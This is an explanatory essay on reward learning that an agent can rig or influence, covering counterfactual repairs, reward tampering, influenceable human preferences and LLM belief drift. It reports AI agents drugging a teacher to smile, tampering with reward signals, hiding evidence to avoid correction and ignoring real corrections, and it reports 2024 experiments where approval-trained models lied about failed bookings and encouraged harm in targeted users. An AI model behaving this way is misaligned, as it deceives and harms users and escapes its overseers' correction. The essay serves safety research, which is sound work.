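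Armstrong warned in 2018 that an uninfluenceable process isn't necessarily a good one. A process that never learns anything is uninfluenceable, and so is one that always follows the infant, as long as the infant's answer is already fixed. Swapping the reward functions in η also keeps a process uninfluenceable, so "learn what the adult wants and do the opposite" meets the definition just as "learn what the adult wants and do it" does.

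## Ways to repair a riggable process, and the gridworld test

A child whose parents disagree can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. Suppose we instead tell the child to take up whatever career its mother *would* recommend, whether or not it asks her. Asking its father no longer changes which career is right, and if the child already knows what its mother would say, it doesn't need to ask anyone. Armstrong and colleagues use this idea, which dates back to 2017 work by Armstrong and O'Rourke, to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They also give an algebraic repair that secures only the weaker property of unriggability, and compare repaired and unrepaired agents in a small simulation.

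### Three envelopes

Suppose designers tell a new agent to maximise a reward function that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago. If the agent obeys, its learning process is uninfluenceable. It can open the envelope or question the writer, but it can't change what the writer wrote. (Nick Bostrom suggested a version of this in 2014, in which the envelope stays hidden and the agent has to infer its contents from whatever else it can learn about people's values.)

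If the agent must instead maximise the function that somebody *will* put in the envelope an hour from now, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the message itself.

The designers can make the process uninfluenceable again by asking for the function that somebody *would have* put in the envelope if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that message is no evidence of what a person would have written without the agent.

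The general version needs a *default policy*, π, which in the last example is to stay switched off. Let ρ be the original learning process. For each environment μ, the probability that a reward function R is correct is:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(h_n | π, μ) × P(R | h_n, ρ), summed over all complete histories h_n

To apply the formula, imagine the agent following the default policy in μ. The first factor is the chance that this produces a particular complete history. The second is the probability that the original learning process would give R after that history. The agent then averages over the environments it might be in, using what it has really observed:

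P(R | h_n, ρ_π) = Σ_μ P(R | η_π, μ) × P(μ | h_n, ξ)

This is the form that the definition of an uninfluenceable process requires, so the repaired process, ρ_π, is uninfluenceable whatever the original was like.

For the child, let the default be to ask its mother. Banking is then correct in every environment where she would say "banker", whatever its father would say. Suppose the child asks its father anyway and he says "banker". What it should conclude depends on its beliefs about its parents:

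- If it knows that they agree, it becomes certain that banking is correct.
- If it thinks that they answer independently, it learns nothing and stays evenly split.
- If it knows that they disagree, it becomes certain that *medicine* is correct.

The original child would have become a banker in all three cases. The repaired child treats its father's answer as evidence about its mother's.

The construction also stops the chess player from reversing its goals, at least if the agent knows that swapping the reward functions doesn't affect the coin. If the default is to leave the functions alone and the coin lands heads, the correct goal is for white to win, because the agent would have learned that goal under the default. Swapping the functions doesn't change this, so the agent has no reason to lose on purpose.

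### What the agent must know, and who picks the default

An agent that uses this construction must predict what would have happened if it had behaved differently. It needs a prior over environments, a forecast of how each one would respond to the default policy, and a rule for turning the imagined history into a reward function. But its evidence comes from the actual history. The prediction may be manageable for an envelope and a delay of an hour, but an agent that has been changing the world for ten years might have very little idea what people would have written if it had never existed.

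In some cases, the designers can make the default happen occasionally, so that the system can learn from real cases. Armstrong proposed this in 2017 for a system that answers questions. The designers decide at random whether anyone will read an answer, and they score the system only when nobody does. The system then has no incentive to choose an answer for its effect on the reader.

The default also determines what counts as correct. A natural default is for the agent to do nothing, which works if people would state their wishes unprompted. This default would be disastrous for the agent that must choose between cake and death, because its programmer answers only when asked. The agent would never ask under the default, so each utility function has a probability of ½ in every environment. The agent's values therefore never change, and it would still rather kill three people than bake one cake,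 even after the programmer says "cake".

Another possible default is a policy designed purely to learn. Imagining this policy is safer than carrying it out, since an agent that cared only about learning might do a lot of damage to get its answers. If the default is to ask the programmer, an agent that can predict the answer "cake" is already certain that cake is correct, as Armstrong's equation 2 requires. But the designers still have to decide how the imaginary agent would ask its questions, because if it would bully people into an answer, the real agent will treat that answer as correct.

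The formula does not prevent a foolish choice of default. If the chess player's default is to swap the functions, the reversed goals become the correct ones. Armstrong remarks in *Learning and manipulating learning* that designers must always specify how facts about the world bear on facts about preferences, and choosing a default is one way to do so.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so the designers must also settle a great deal in advance. Even for a simple default such as "ask a parent", they must define "ask" and "parent" in terms the agent can use. The paper leaves open whether some "almost unriggable" process might be easier to specify and to change later.

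### Two designs drawn as diagrams

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes two designs with uninfluenceable learning processes, one of which uses the counterfactual construction. Everitt and Hutter published the paper in 2019 and revised it in 2021 with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna. The revision defines an uninfluenceable process as one whose expected result is the same whatever the agent does. Armstrong and colleagues call that property unriggability and use "uninfluenceable" for a stronger one, which both designs also have.

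The paper analyses each design with a *causal influence diagram*. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it makes a decision. Two rules then help to identify the agent's incentives:

- The agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.
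- If every path from that thing to a reward passes through one of the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

An arrow means only that an effect is possible, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't show that the agent has one.

In ordinary *reward modelling*, a program estimates a reward function from people's feedback and the agent maximises the estimate. The agent's action affects the feedback, which affects the estimate and therefore the reward. The agent can increase its reward this way without making any further decision, so it may have a reason to tamper with the feedback.

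The 2019 version illustrates this on the grid of rocks and diamonds. The user is equally likely to like or dislike each kind of object, so the true reward for bringing one to the goal area is either 1 or −1. The grid contains an expert who reports the user's tastes correctly. A fool, who is happy with anything, always reports that the user likes both.

Suppose there is one rock and one diamond, and no penalty for walking. An agent that asks the expert will collect only what the user likes, and can expect to score ½ for each object, or 1 in total. An agent that accepts any answer as true can ask the fool, collect both objects and give itself a score of 2, although their true value averages 0.

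**Direct learning.** In the diagram for this design, an arrow runs directly from the user's true reward function to the reward, and arrows from the feedback lead only to the agent's later decisions. By the second rule, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative about what the user wants. An agent that knows the fool always gives the same report will ignore that report and visit the expert.

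This guarantee holds only if the feedback affects nothing except the agent's own choices. The same condition applies to the guarantee for an agent that plans as if its reward function will never change.

The designers must also tell the agent how likely each piece of feedback is, given the user's true reward function and the circumstances. The agent can't learn this from experience, because it never observes the true function. If the designers wrongly make the fool as credible as the expert, the agent may ask both and average their answers. The designers could assume that users pursue what they want more or less rationally, but that assumption doesn't cover feedback that the agent has corrupted.

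**Counterfactual reward modelling** uses a diagram with two copies of most of the circles. One represents what really happens, and the other represents what would have happened if a fixed "safe" policy had chosen the actions. The reward depends on the *real* state of the world and the *imagined* reward function. No arrow runs from the agent's real actions to the imagined feedback, so tampering with the real feedback doesn't change the goal. Because the two copies have the same starting state and the same user, the agent can still learn about the imagined feedback from the real feedback.

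On the grid, the safe policy might stay in the left half, where the agent can reach the expert but not the fool. Once the agent has explored enough to know what the expert would report, it can use that report as its goal. It can trust this imagined feedback because the safe policy wouldn't have corrupted it. Everitt and his co-authors suggest that designers could train a safe policy in a sealed simulation and stop while it is still less capable than a person.

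This design is less sensitive to mistakes about how feedback reflects the user's wishes, but it needs a good model of what the feedback would have been. The agent can learn such a model if the feedback comes from a stable process that works the same way in the real world and the imagined one. Both designs may take a lot of computation.

They also share some unwelcome behaviour. An agent with a reason to make feedback more informative might interrogate its user by force. It may also ignore a real correction. A direct learner ignores feedback it judges uninformative, and it may be wrong. A counterfactual agent ignores any correction that people wouldn't have made under the safe policy. If the designers see it make an alarming mistake and change its reward function in response, it carries on as before, because under the safe policy it wouldn't have made the mistake and they wouldn't have changed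 the function.

An agent that plans as if its current reward function will never change accepts such corrections, but it doesn't prepare for them. Agents of the two uninfluenceable designs do prepare, because their plans account for the fact that they may learn more about their goal. That could make them more careful about side effects that they might later learn are bad.

The diagrams look different from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, but in a 2020 post comparing the two approaches, Armstrong found he could translate one into the other. He divides each observation into *data*, which tells the agent about the reward function, and a *state*, which the reward function scores. The user's true reward function then becomes part of the environment, since the agent learns about it only through the data.

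If the path is missing, the agent has no motive to influence people, but it can still influence them. The discussion in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) illustrates this with an example about recommended posts. *Path-specific objectives for safer agent incentives* (2022) generalises the approach to other things that agents shouldn't use as a means to an end. Designers mark some parts of the world as "delicate", such as the tastes of a recommendation system's users. They then train the agent to maximise only the effects on its reward that don't pass through the delicate parts.

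### A correction after each action

The algebraic repair is in an appendix to the 2020 paper. It leaves the original learning process in place and adds a correcting reward function after each action, chosen so that the action can't change the average. It also needs a default policy, π, and works like this:

1. Calculate the reward function that the original process would produce on average if the agent followed the default from the start. Call this the target.
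2. When the agent takes an action, calculate the average that the original process would now produce if the agent followed the default from then on.
3. Subtract this average from the target. The difference is the correction.
4. Add the correction to every reward function that the original process might still produce. After the next observation, the new expected reward function becomes the target for the following action.

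For an action a after the history h_m, the correction is:

T(h_m a) = e_new(h_m) − Σ_o P(o | h_m a, ξ) × e_old(h_m a o)

Here e_old is the expected reward function under the original process and e_new is the target. By construction, the average of the new expected reward functions after any action equals the target before that action, so the repaired process is unriggable.

For example, suppose the mother is sure to say "banker", the father is sure to say "doctor", and the default is to ask the mother. The target is then the banking function, R_B. Asking the mother needs no correction. Asking the father would lead to the medical function, R_D, so the correction R_B − R_D is added, which gives R_D + (R_B − R_D) = R_B. The child therefore becomes a banker whichever parent it asks.

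The appendix gives another example in which the correction has a stranger effect. An agent can take action a or a′, and then sees o or o′ with equal probability. After a, the reward function R is correct whatever the agent sees. After a′, R is correct if the agent sees o, and R′ is correct if the agent sees o′. The process is riggable because the action changes the average reward function, which is R after a and ½R + ½R′ after a′.

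If the default is a, the target is R, so action a needs no correction. For a′, the correction is R − (½R + ½R′) = ½R − ½R′. Adding this to R gives 3⁄2R − ½R′, and adding it to R′ gives ½R + ½R′. The two results average to R, as required.

The appendix uses only a as the default. With a′ as the default, the same calculation gives a target of ½R + ½R′ and a correction of ½R′ − ½R for a.

| What happens | Original process | Repaired, default a | Repaired, default a′ |
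|---|---|---|---|
| a, then either observation | R | R | ½R + ½R′ |
| a′, then o | R | 3/2 R − 1/2 R′ | R |
| a′, then o′ | R′ | ½R + ½R′ | R′ |

The function 3/2 R − 1/2 R′ isn't a mixture of R and R′, because one of its weights is negative. An agent with this function loses half a point for every point it scores by R′. If R′ measured people's health and R ignored it, the agent would gain by making people ill, although neither original function rewards that. So even if the designers had checked that every candidate they listed was harmless, the repaired agent might not be. With a′ as the default, all the repaired functions in this example are ordinary mixtures, so the choice of default matters here too.

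The counterfactual construction uses only functions that were already candidates, because it only averages the original probabilities. With a as the default, the construction makes R correct in every case, and the agent ignores what it sees after a′.

The algebraic repair needs less knowledge because it uses only the agent's forecasts of what will follow each action. The agent never has to work out what *would have* followed an action it didn't take. But because the repair corrects only the average, it doesn't change a process that is already unriggable. In the chess example, every correction is zero, so the player still swaps its goals and loses on purpose.

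### The gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested only the counterfactual repair. Their simulation models the child's question on a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Money lies one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. The banking function gives 10 for reaching the money, and the medical function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Both subtract 0.1 for every turn. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object, walks into a wall, or takes ten steps.

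The first parent the agent visits tells it which reward function is correct. If it visits neither, each function keeps a probability of ½. Armstrong and colleagues call an agent that learns this way the *standard* agent. The *counterfactual* agent uses the repaired process, and its default policy is to go east three times. That policy would take it to its mother and then into the wall, so the correct reward function is whichever one she would name.

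Both agents were trained by Q-learning, with results averaged over 1,000 runs of each setup. An agent can be in any of 12 squares and can be certain of banking, certain of medicine, or evenly split, which makes 36 states. The exploration rate during training was 0.1. The problem that rigging causes for Q-learning doesn't arise here, because the two reward functions disagree only about the money and the stethoscope. Reaching either one ends the episode, so the agent's estimate is already final.

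The table gives the best policy for each agent under four different priors. The true score is the score by the mother's answer.

| What the agent believes about its parents | Standard agent | Its own estimate of its score | Its true score | Counterfactual agent | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
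| Both will say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| They answer independently, with even odds | Asks its father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks its mother and follows her answer | 5.0 |
| They agree, with even odds of either answer | Asks its father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asks its father and follows his answer | 5.2 |

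Under the first prior, the standard agent knows what its mother will say but has to visit her for the answer to count. Visiting her and then collecting the money takes five turns, so this plan scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. Going straight to the money takes one turn and would score 9.9 by the banking function, but the undecided agent rates this plan at only ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The detour is a sacrifice with certainty because it takes four extra turns, for which both reward functions subtract 0.4.

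When both parents will say "doctor", the standard agent has the opposite problem and avoids asking, although it can predict the answer. It would score 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if it asked its father, but it can credit itself with 4.9 if it asks nobody and takes the money. By the medical function, it then scores −0.1. The silent cake-or-death agent also avoided asking. Both parents would give the same answer here, so the process is riggable only because the agent can choose not to ask.

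With independent parents, the process is unriggable but influenceable. A visit to the father takes three turns in all and one to the mother takes five, so the standard agent prefers its father. It expects to score 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", for an average of 5.2. Its true score depends on what its mother would have said, and there are four equally likely cases:

- Both would say "banker". The agent takes the money and scores 9.7.
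- Both would say "doctor". It takes the stethoscope and scores 0.7.
- Its father says "banker" and its mother would say "doctor". It takes the money, which is worth nothing by the medical function, and scores −0.3.
- Its father says "doctor" and its mother would say "banker". It takes the stethoscope, which is worth nothing by the banking function, and scores −0.3.

The average is (9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3) / 4 = 2.45. The agent would have done better to ask nobody and go straight for the money, which scores 9.9 half the time and −0.1 the other half, a true average of 4.9. Asking its mother is only slightly better, at ½ × 9.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 5.0. These small differences may be one reason Q-learning took a long time to find the best policies under this prior.

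If the parents agree, the father's answer reveals the mother's. The original process is then already uninfluenceable, so the repair changes nothing and both agents take the shorter walk.

Anyone can work out these policies by hand, so the simulation mainly confirms that a standard training method finds them. It doesn't test the hardest part of the repair, which is predicting what the agent would have learned under the default. The prior gives the counterfactual agent all the information it needs for this prediction, including its mother's exact answer in two of the four cases.

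The true scores also assume that the mother is right by definition, because the default policy asks her. If the default policy asked the father, the standard agent's 5.2 with independent parents would be its true score, and the counterfactual agent would behave identically. But where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor", "doctor" would be the correct answer. The standard agent would still visit its mother and take the money, for a true score of −0.5 instead of 9.5. If the default policy asked nobody, the two functions would always have equal weight. The counterfactual agent would then take the money at once under all four priors, even when both parents would have told it to become a doctor.

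## Objections, and learning from people who can be influenced, 2021 to 2026

An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process can still have a strong incentive to manipulate the person teaching it. Koen Holtman, who also works on mathematical designs for safe agents, raised this objection to the 2020 paper in 2021. He liked the plan of defining safety properties and proving things about them, but thought the paper's approach was most likely a dead end.

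### A reward for smiles

Holtman's example is an agent whose reward function counts how often its teacher smiles during an episode. The agent is certain of this function from the start and stays certain whatever happens. Because it never learns anything, its learning process is uninfluenceable and therefore unriggable. Yet the agent could get an excellent score by injecting its teacher with a drug that makes people smile.

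One can reply that Armstrong and colleagues set out to judge learning processes, not the goals those processes produce. The drug doesn't change what the agent is trying to do. Armstrong had also listed unbiased learning and safe learning as separate aims in 2016. So the example shows that uninfluenceable learning isn't enough for safety, but the paper doesn't claim that it is.

I think the reply is correct but leaves much of the objection unanswered. Designers turn to learning because they can't write down the right goal, so they can't promise that whatever the agent learns will be harmless. Many of the goals they might want it to learn are also about people. An agent that has learned, without rigging, that its teacher wants to be cheerful has nearly the same reason to use the drug. The condition removes the motive to manipulate a teacher into giving an easier goal, but not the motive that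 arises when the goal itself depends on the teacher's state of mind.

Holtman wanted further constraints, based on a model that separates the teacher's mind from the rest of the environment. He suggested the causal diagrams in the 2019 paper on reward tampering as a starting point. But the two uninfluenceable designs in that paper would also use the drug if the user's true reward function counted smiles. Later work on path-specific objectives seems closer to what he wanted, because designers could mark the teacher's mood as delicate.

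Holtman also worried about the agent's beliefs. If a teacher's answers plainly depend on how the agent behaves, designers could still make the learning process uninfluenceable by giving the agent a prior under which they don't. But an agent with such odd beliefs might act dangerously or waste a lot of effort. Holtman tried to construct a clear example and didn't find one. He would have preferred to look first for constraints on the real environment, and to work on the agent's prior only if the environment couldn't meet them. In the case of the envelope that somebody sealed an hour ago, the environment itself prevents the influence, since the agent can't change the past.

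### A message and what it stands for

If the smile counter were only one of several candidate goals, the agent might ask its teacher and find out that she wants something else. But Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that evidence can't correct every error about an agent's goal. They consider an idealised agent whose observations inform it about its goal, and find that it can never separate a message from its *referent*, the thing the message is about. When people send a large reward to show that something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

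For example, suppose a robot receives a signal of 1 on days when its owner finds the kitchen clean, and 0 on other days. The robot gives a 99% probability to the function that rewards a clean kitchen and 1% to the function that rewards a signal of 1. On ordinary days, the two functions fit the record equally well. The robot could experiment by leaving the kitchen dirty and forcing the signal to read 1. This is a real reward only under the second function, but both functions predict that the robot will observe a 1, so the probabilities stay at 99% and 1%.

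A 1% probability that the signal is the right goal can be enough to make the robot tamper, because it can pursue both goals at once. Suppose it cleans the kitchen on 60 days out of 100. With an accurate signal, it scores 60 by either function. If it cleans just as often and also fixes the signal at 1, it still scores 60 for the kitchen but 100 for the signal. Tampering raises its expected score by 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, so it will tamper unless doing so loses it more than that in other ways.

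This learning process is uninfluenceable because the correct function is a fixed fact about the owner. The robot still tampers because one of the goals it considers plausible rewards tampering. Everitt and Hutter had identified the same candidate in 2016, a utility function that rates each state by whatever the sensors report. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem and have concerns about all of them. These include *myopia* (an agent that ignores the future), imitation of people, risk aversion, and *quantilization*, in which the agent picks at random among fairly good actions instead of seeking the best one.

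The argument assumes that the agent initially gives the signal function a nonzero probability. Designers could avoid its conclusion by excluding every such function beforehand, but that is as hard here as it was for Everitt and Hutter's agent.

### Goals that people can correct

Developers usually want to be able to correct a system after switching it on. Armstrong and colleagues concede that allowing such corrections almost certainly makes the system's learning process riggable.

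The reason is that people base their corrections on what the agent does. Suppose the robot's owner will change its task from cooking to washing if she sees that it has broken a plate, and the robot has a 30% chance of breaking one. The expected probability of washing is 0.3 if the robot leaves the pieces where they fall and 0 if it hides them. The robot can therefore influence its own goal by hiding the evidence, so the process is riggable. To prevent this, the designers would have to fix in advance the correct task for each situation, so that the owner's reaction could reveal it but not change it.

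Armstrong and colleagues didn't define the "almost unriggable" processes that they hoped would be easier to correct, but one of their examples suggests a definition. In it, a child loses 1 point for asking its mother, and the two careers differ in score by 9 points. The child asks her only if doing so raises the probability of the better-scoring career by more than one ninth.

The same calculation works for any number of reward functions. Suppose that no choice of policy can move more than a fraction δ of the agent's expected final probability from some reward functions to others, and that all scores lie within a range of width W. The agent can then gain at most δ × W by moving that probability. So if one policy is certain to score worse than another by more than δ × W under every reward function, the agent won't choose it. For example, with δ = 0.01 and scores from 0 to 100, the agent would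 never accept a certain loss of more than 1 point.

This bound makes the hope more precise, but it isn't very reassuring, because δ depends on how well the agent can persuade and deceive the people who correct it. A strong agent may be able to thoroughly rig a process that is almost unriggable for a weak one.

### When no fixed preference lies behind the answers

An uninfluenceable process needs some fact for the agent to learn. There may be no such fact if, as Armstrong suggested in 2018, people form their preferences partly through interacting with the system. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that we then can't tell a system that respects people's choices from one that has shaped what they want if we ask only whether it satisfies the preferences they express.

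*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and four co-authors, models this situation formally. A standard *Markov decision process* has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their *dynamic reward* version adds a set of *cognitive states*. A cognitive state, written θ, includes anything about a person that affects how they judge events, such as their beliefs, moods and preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and an action can change both the state of the world and θ.

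In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural view. Under his natural view, being shown a theory is worth −100 and being left alone is worth 10. Under his influenced view, they are worth 100 and −100 respectively. Each view also applies to what the system should do while he holds the other view. No policy is best under both views, a situation the researchers call *normatively ambiguous*.

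Over three steps, the result depends on whose judgment counts:

| Which of Bob's views scores the steps | Show theories at every step | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The view he holds at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| The view he starts with | −300 | 30 |
| The view he ends with | 300 | 30 |

The last row uses a riggable agent's rule, which scores a complete history by the reward function the agent has at the end. Under this rule, the system would influence Bob even with only one step.

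Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives by testing them on several examples. One, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it. A system could motivate him to, but he would dislike being a poet. The table shows what the system does under each objective if Bob starts with his natural view and Derek starts with his ambition.

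| Objective | How it scores the system | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's view at that step | Influences him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Every step by the last view | Influences him | Influences him until the last step |
| Initial reward | Every step by the first view | Leaves him alone | Influences him |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the view the person would have held if the system had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Influences him |
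| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the system may not alter how the person's views develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Only the present step, by the present view | Leaves him alone | Influences him |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one view that the designers select | Depends on the view | Depends on the view |
| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that every view the person could come to hold rates at least as highly as doing nothing, then picks one that no other allowed policy improves on | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

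Initial reward is uninfluenceable in the 2020 sense, because Derek's first view is settled before the system acts. Natural shifts reward resembles the counterfactual repair, with inaction as the default. Both still push Derek into poetry. Neither gives the system a reason to change his views for the sake of an easier goal, but fulfilling his present ambition changes his views anyway. He then spends his days in a life that he rates at −10 per step. (It is debatable whether the system has wronged him by helping with his greatest ambition. Carroll and his co-authors mark this as a bad result but say that readers may object to their verdicts.)

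The two objectives that leave both men alone make the system do nothing, which is of little use in an assistant. Inaction isn't always right either. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and a system could nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but after exercising she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Her case has the same numbers as Bob's, so a system whose objective depends only on those numbers must either nudge Diana and turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, or leave both of them as they are. Treating the two cases differently requires a judgment about which influences are legitimate.

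Limiting how far ahead the system plans doesn't avoid this judgment. Carroll and colleagues analyze real-time reward in cases with two possible views and an irreversible change from one to the other. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the average score per step afterward can be higher than the best average without it. But a system that considers only the next step has other incentives to influence people. For example, it will show them clickbait because it ignores the disappointment that follows.

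The paper defines "uninfluenceable" differently from the 2020 definition. It calls a person's reward function uninfluenceable if their views would develop the same way under every policy as under inaction. This is a condition on the environment, of the kind Holtman wanted to look for first, and it would protect Bob and Derek. It fails whenever the system can change what someone thinks, so it does not hold in most settings where people would use an assistant.

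Carroll and colleagues doubt that everyone has a "true" reward function behind all the changes, and think that designers couldn't find it in any case. To find it, either the learning method would have to correct for every bias and change of mind in people's feedback, or people would have to give feedback from an ideal state of mind that nobody can reach. This makes the 2020 definition hard to apply even where a fixed preference exists, because nobody knows how to write the rule η for human preferences.

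### Language models trained for approval

Experiments on trained models show that training for approval can teach a model to manipulate the people who give it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to give more responses like the approved ones and fewer like the disapproved ones.

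They used about 128,000 opening situations of four types:

- In conversations resembling therapy, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse or violence. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with bookings, and the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
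- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to go ahead.
- Users asked political questions. The model learned to agree strongly with their opinions, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Similar training had the same effect on Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

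In one test with the therapy conversations, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from details of their background and to encourage only them, giving everyone else appropriate advice. It then scored the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Attempts to prevent the manipulation worked only partly. Safety examples made little difference even when they made up 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the data. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about the error but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

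These results show models influencing the people giving feedback, or at least simulated people, but not steering a learned reward, because the system has no separate estimate of what users want. It gets a fixed reward for each thumbs up, as Holtman's agent does for each smile. The models learned to manipulate users even though a fixed reward can't be rigged. If a developer treated each thumbs up as evidence of what the user wanted, the same behaviour would count as rigging, since the model could change the evidence.

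The advice about smoking comes closest to the case of Bob. Users who take the harmful action have a good experience and may then rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model is rewarded for changing how they will judge it. Williams and colleagues call this part of the setup unrealistic. They also didn't test real users, because of the cost and ethical problems. They cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions, which is also a way of influencing the people who give feedback.

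They also cite another 2024 study, on tampering with the reward itself, in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks designed to lead from flattery to tampering. The models tampered only in very rare cases. The direct tests of whether an agent will steer a reward function it is still learning are small simulations, like the one with the child and its parents. The designers of these simulations wrote the learning rule by hand and could calculate the best policy in advance.

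### Beliefs that drift predictably

Other experiments test whether language models conserve expected evidence. They measure only beliefs, and no reward depends on the answers, but they matter here because the proof that uninfluenceable learning is unriggable assumes that the agent updates as a Bayesian. If a language model's estimates drift in a predictable direction, the proof does not cover a design that relies on the model to estimate people's preferences.

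He et al. found that models drift toward their initial beliefs. They measured the drift by fitting a straight line that predicts each change in belief from the earlier belief. The line's slope, which they call the Martingale Score, should be zero for a Bayesian. With a score of 0.1, a model that starts at 80% moves up, on average, 5 percentage points more (or down 5 points less) than one that starts at 30%.

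They tested six models on three kinds of question, each with three instructions. When a model reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 combinations gave a positive score. The average per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for reviews of academic papers and 0.103 for value-laden questions. Telling models to think critically hardly helped, lowering the average across the experiments from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated forecasts, 12 of 18 scores were negative, but none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

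In a later study of newer models, the drift went the other way. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, had five leading models choose batches of experiments in areas such as protein engineering and catalysis, with the results of each batch available before the next choice. A judge model read each model's reasoning and estimated how likely that model thought each option was to belong to the best design. The study analyzed 13,484 pieces of reasoning from 1,350 simulated research campaigns.

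The models overreacted to new results. Their scores were negative at every step, whether or not the prompt contained the chemical details. Their beliefs also moved more than the reduction in their uncertainty warranted, according to the test that Augenblick and Rabin applied to human forecasters. Their beliefs moved most after the first results.

Akke and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the Martingale Score. If a judge overestimates a model's initial belief, the next estimate will probably be lower, even if the model's belief hasn't changed. Such errors lower the slope, so the original score can make a perfectly rational agent, whose expected slope is zero, appear to overreact. This flaw doesn't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, because it biases slopes in the opposite direction. If the judge's errors were independent from one step to the next, the real drift was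 probably larger than He and colleagues reported.

The two findings are compatible because the experiments gave the models different things to respond to. In the first, the models mostly reasoned about information they already had, and their opinions became more entrenched. In the second, they received new, noisy data and gave it too much weight.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for a judge by reading the probabilities of multiple-choice answers directly from the model. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its previous answers in view. Those answers gave it no new information about the world, so its average probability for each answer should have stayed the same. Instead, the average shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. First showing the model five answers that it had generated independently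 removed most of the shift. Further training also reduced the shift, without making the model less accurate. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the beliefs to form a martingale.

Predictable drift could give an agent a new way to rig its learning. If longer reasoning strengthens whatever a model is inclined to believe about its user's wishes, the model could strengthen that belief just by reasoning for longer. None of these experiments gave the models a reason to do so.

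A Martingale Score of zero would not show that a model's learning is unriggable either, because once a child has decided which parent to ask, the child's beliefs don't drift, whichever parent it is. To detect rigging, an experimenter would have to let a model choose between sources of evidence about its goal, then compare what the model expects to conclude from each.
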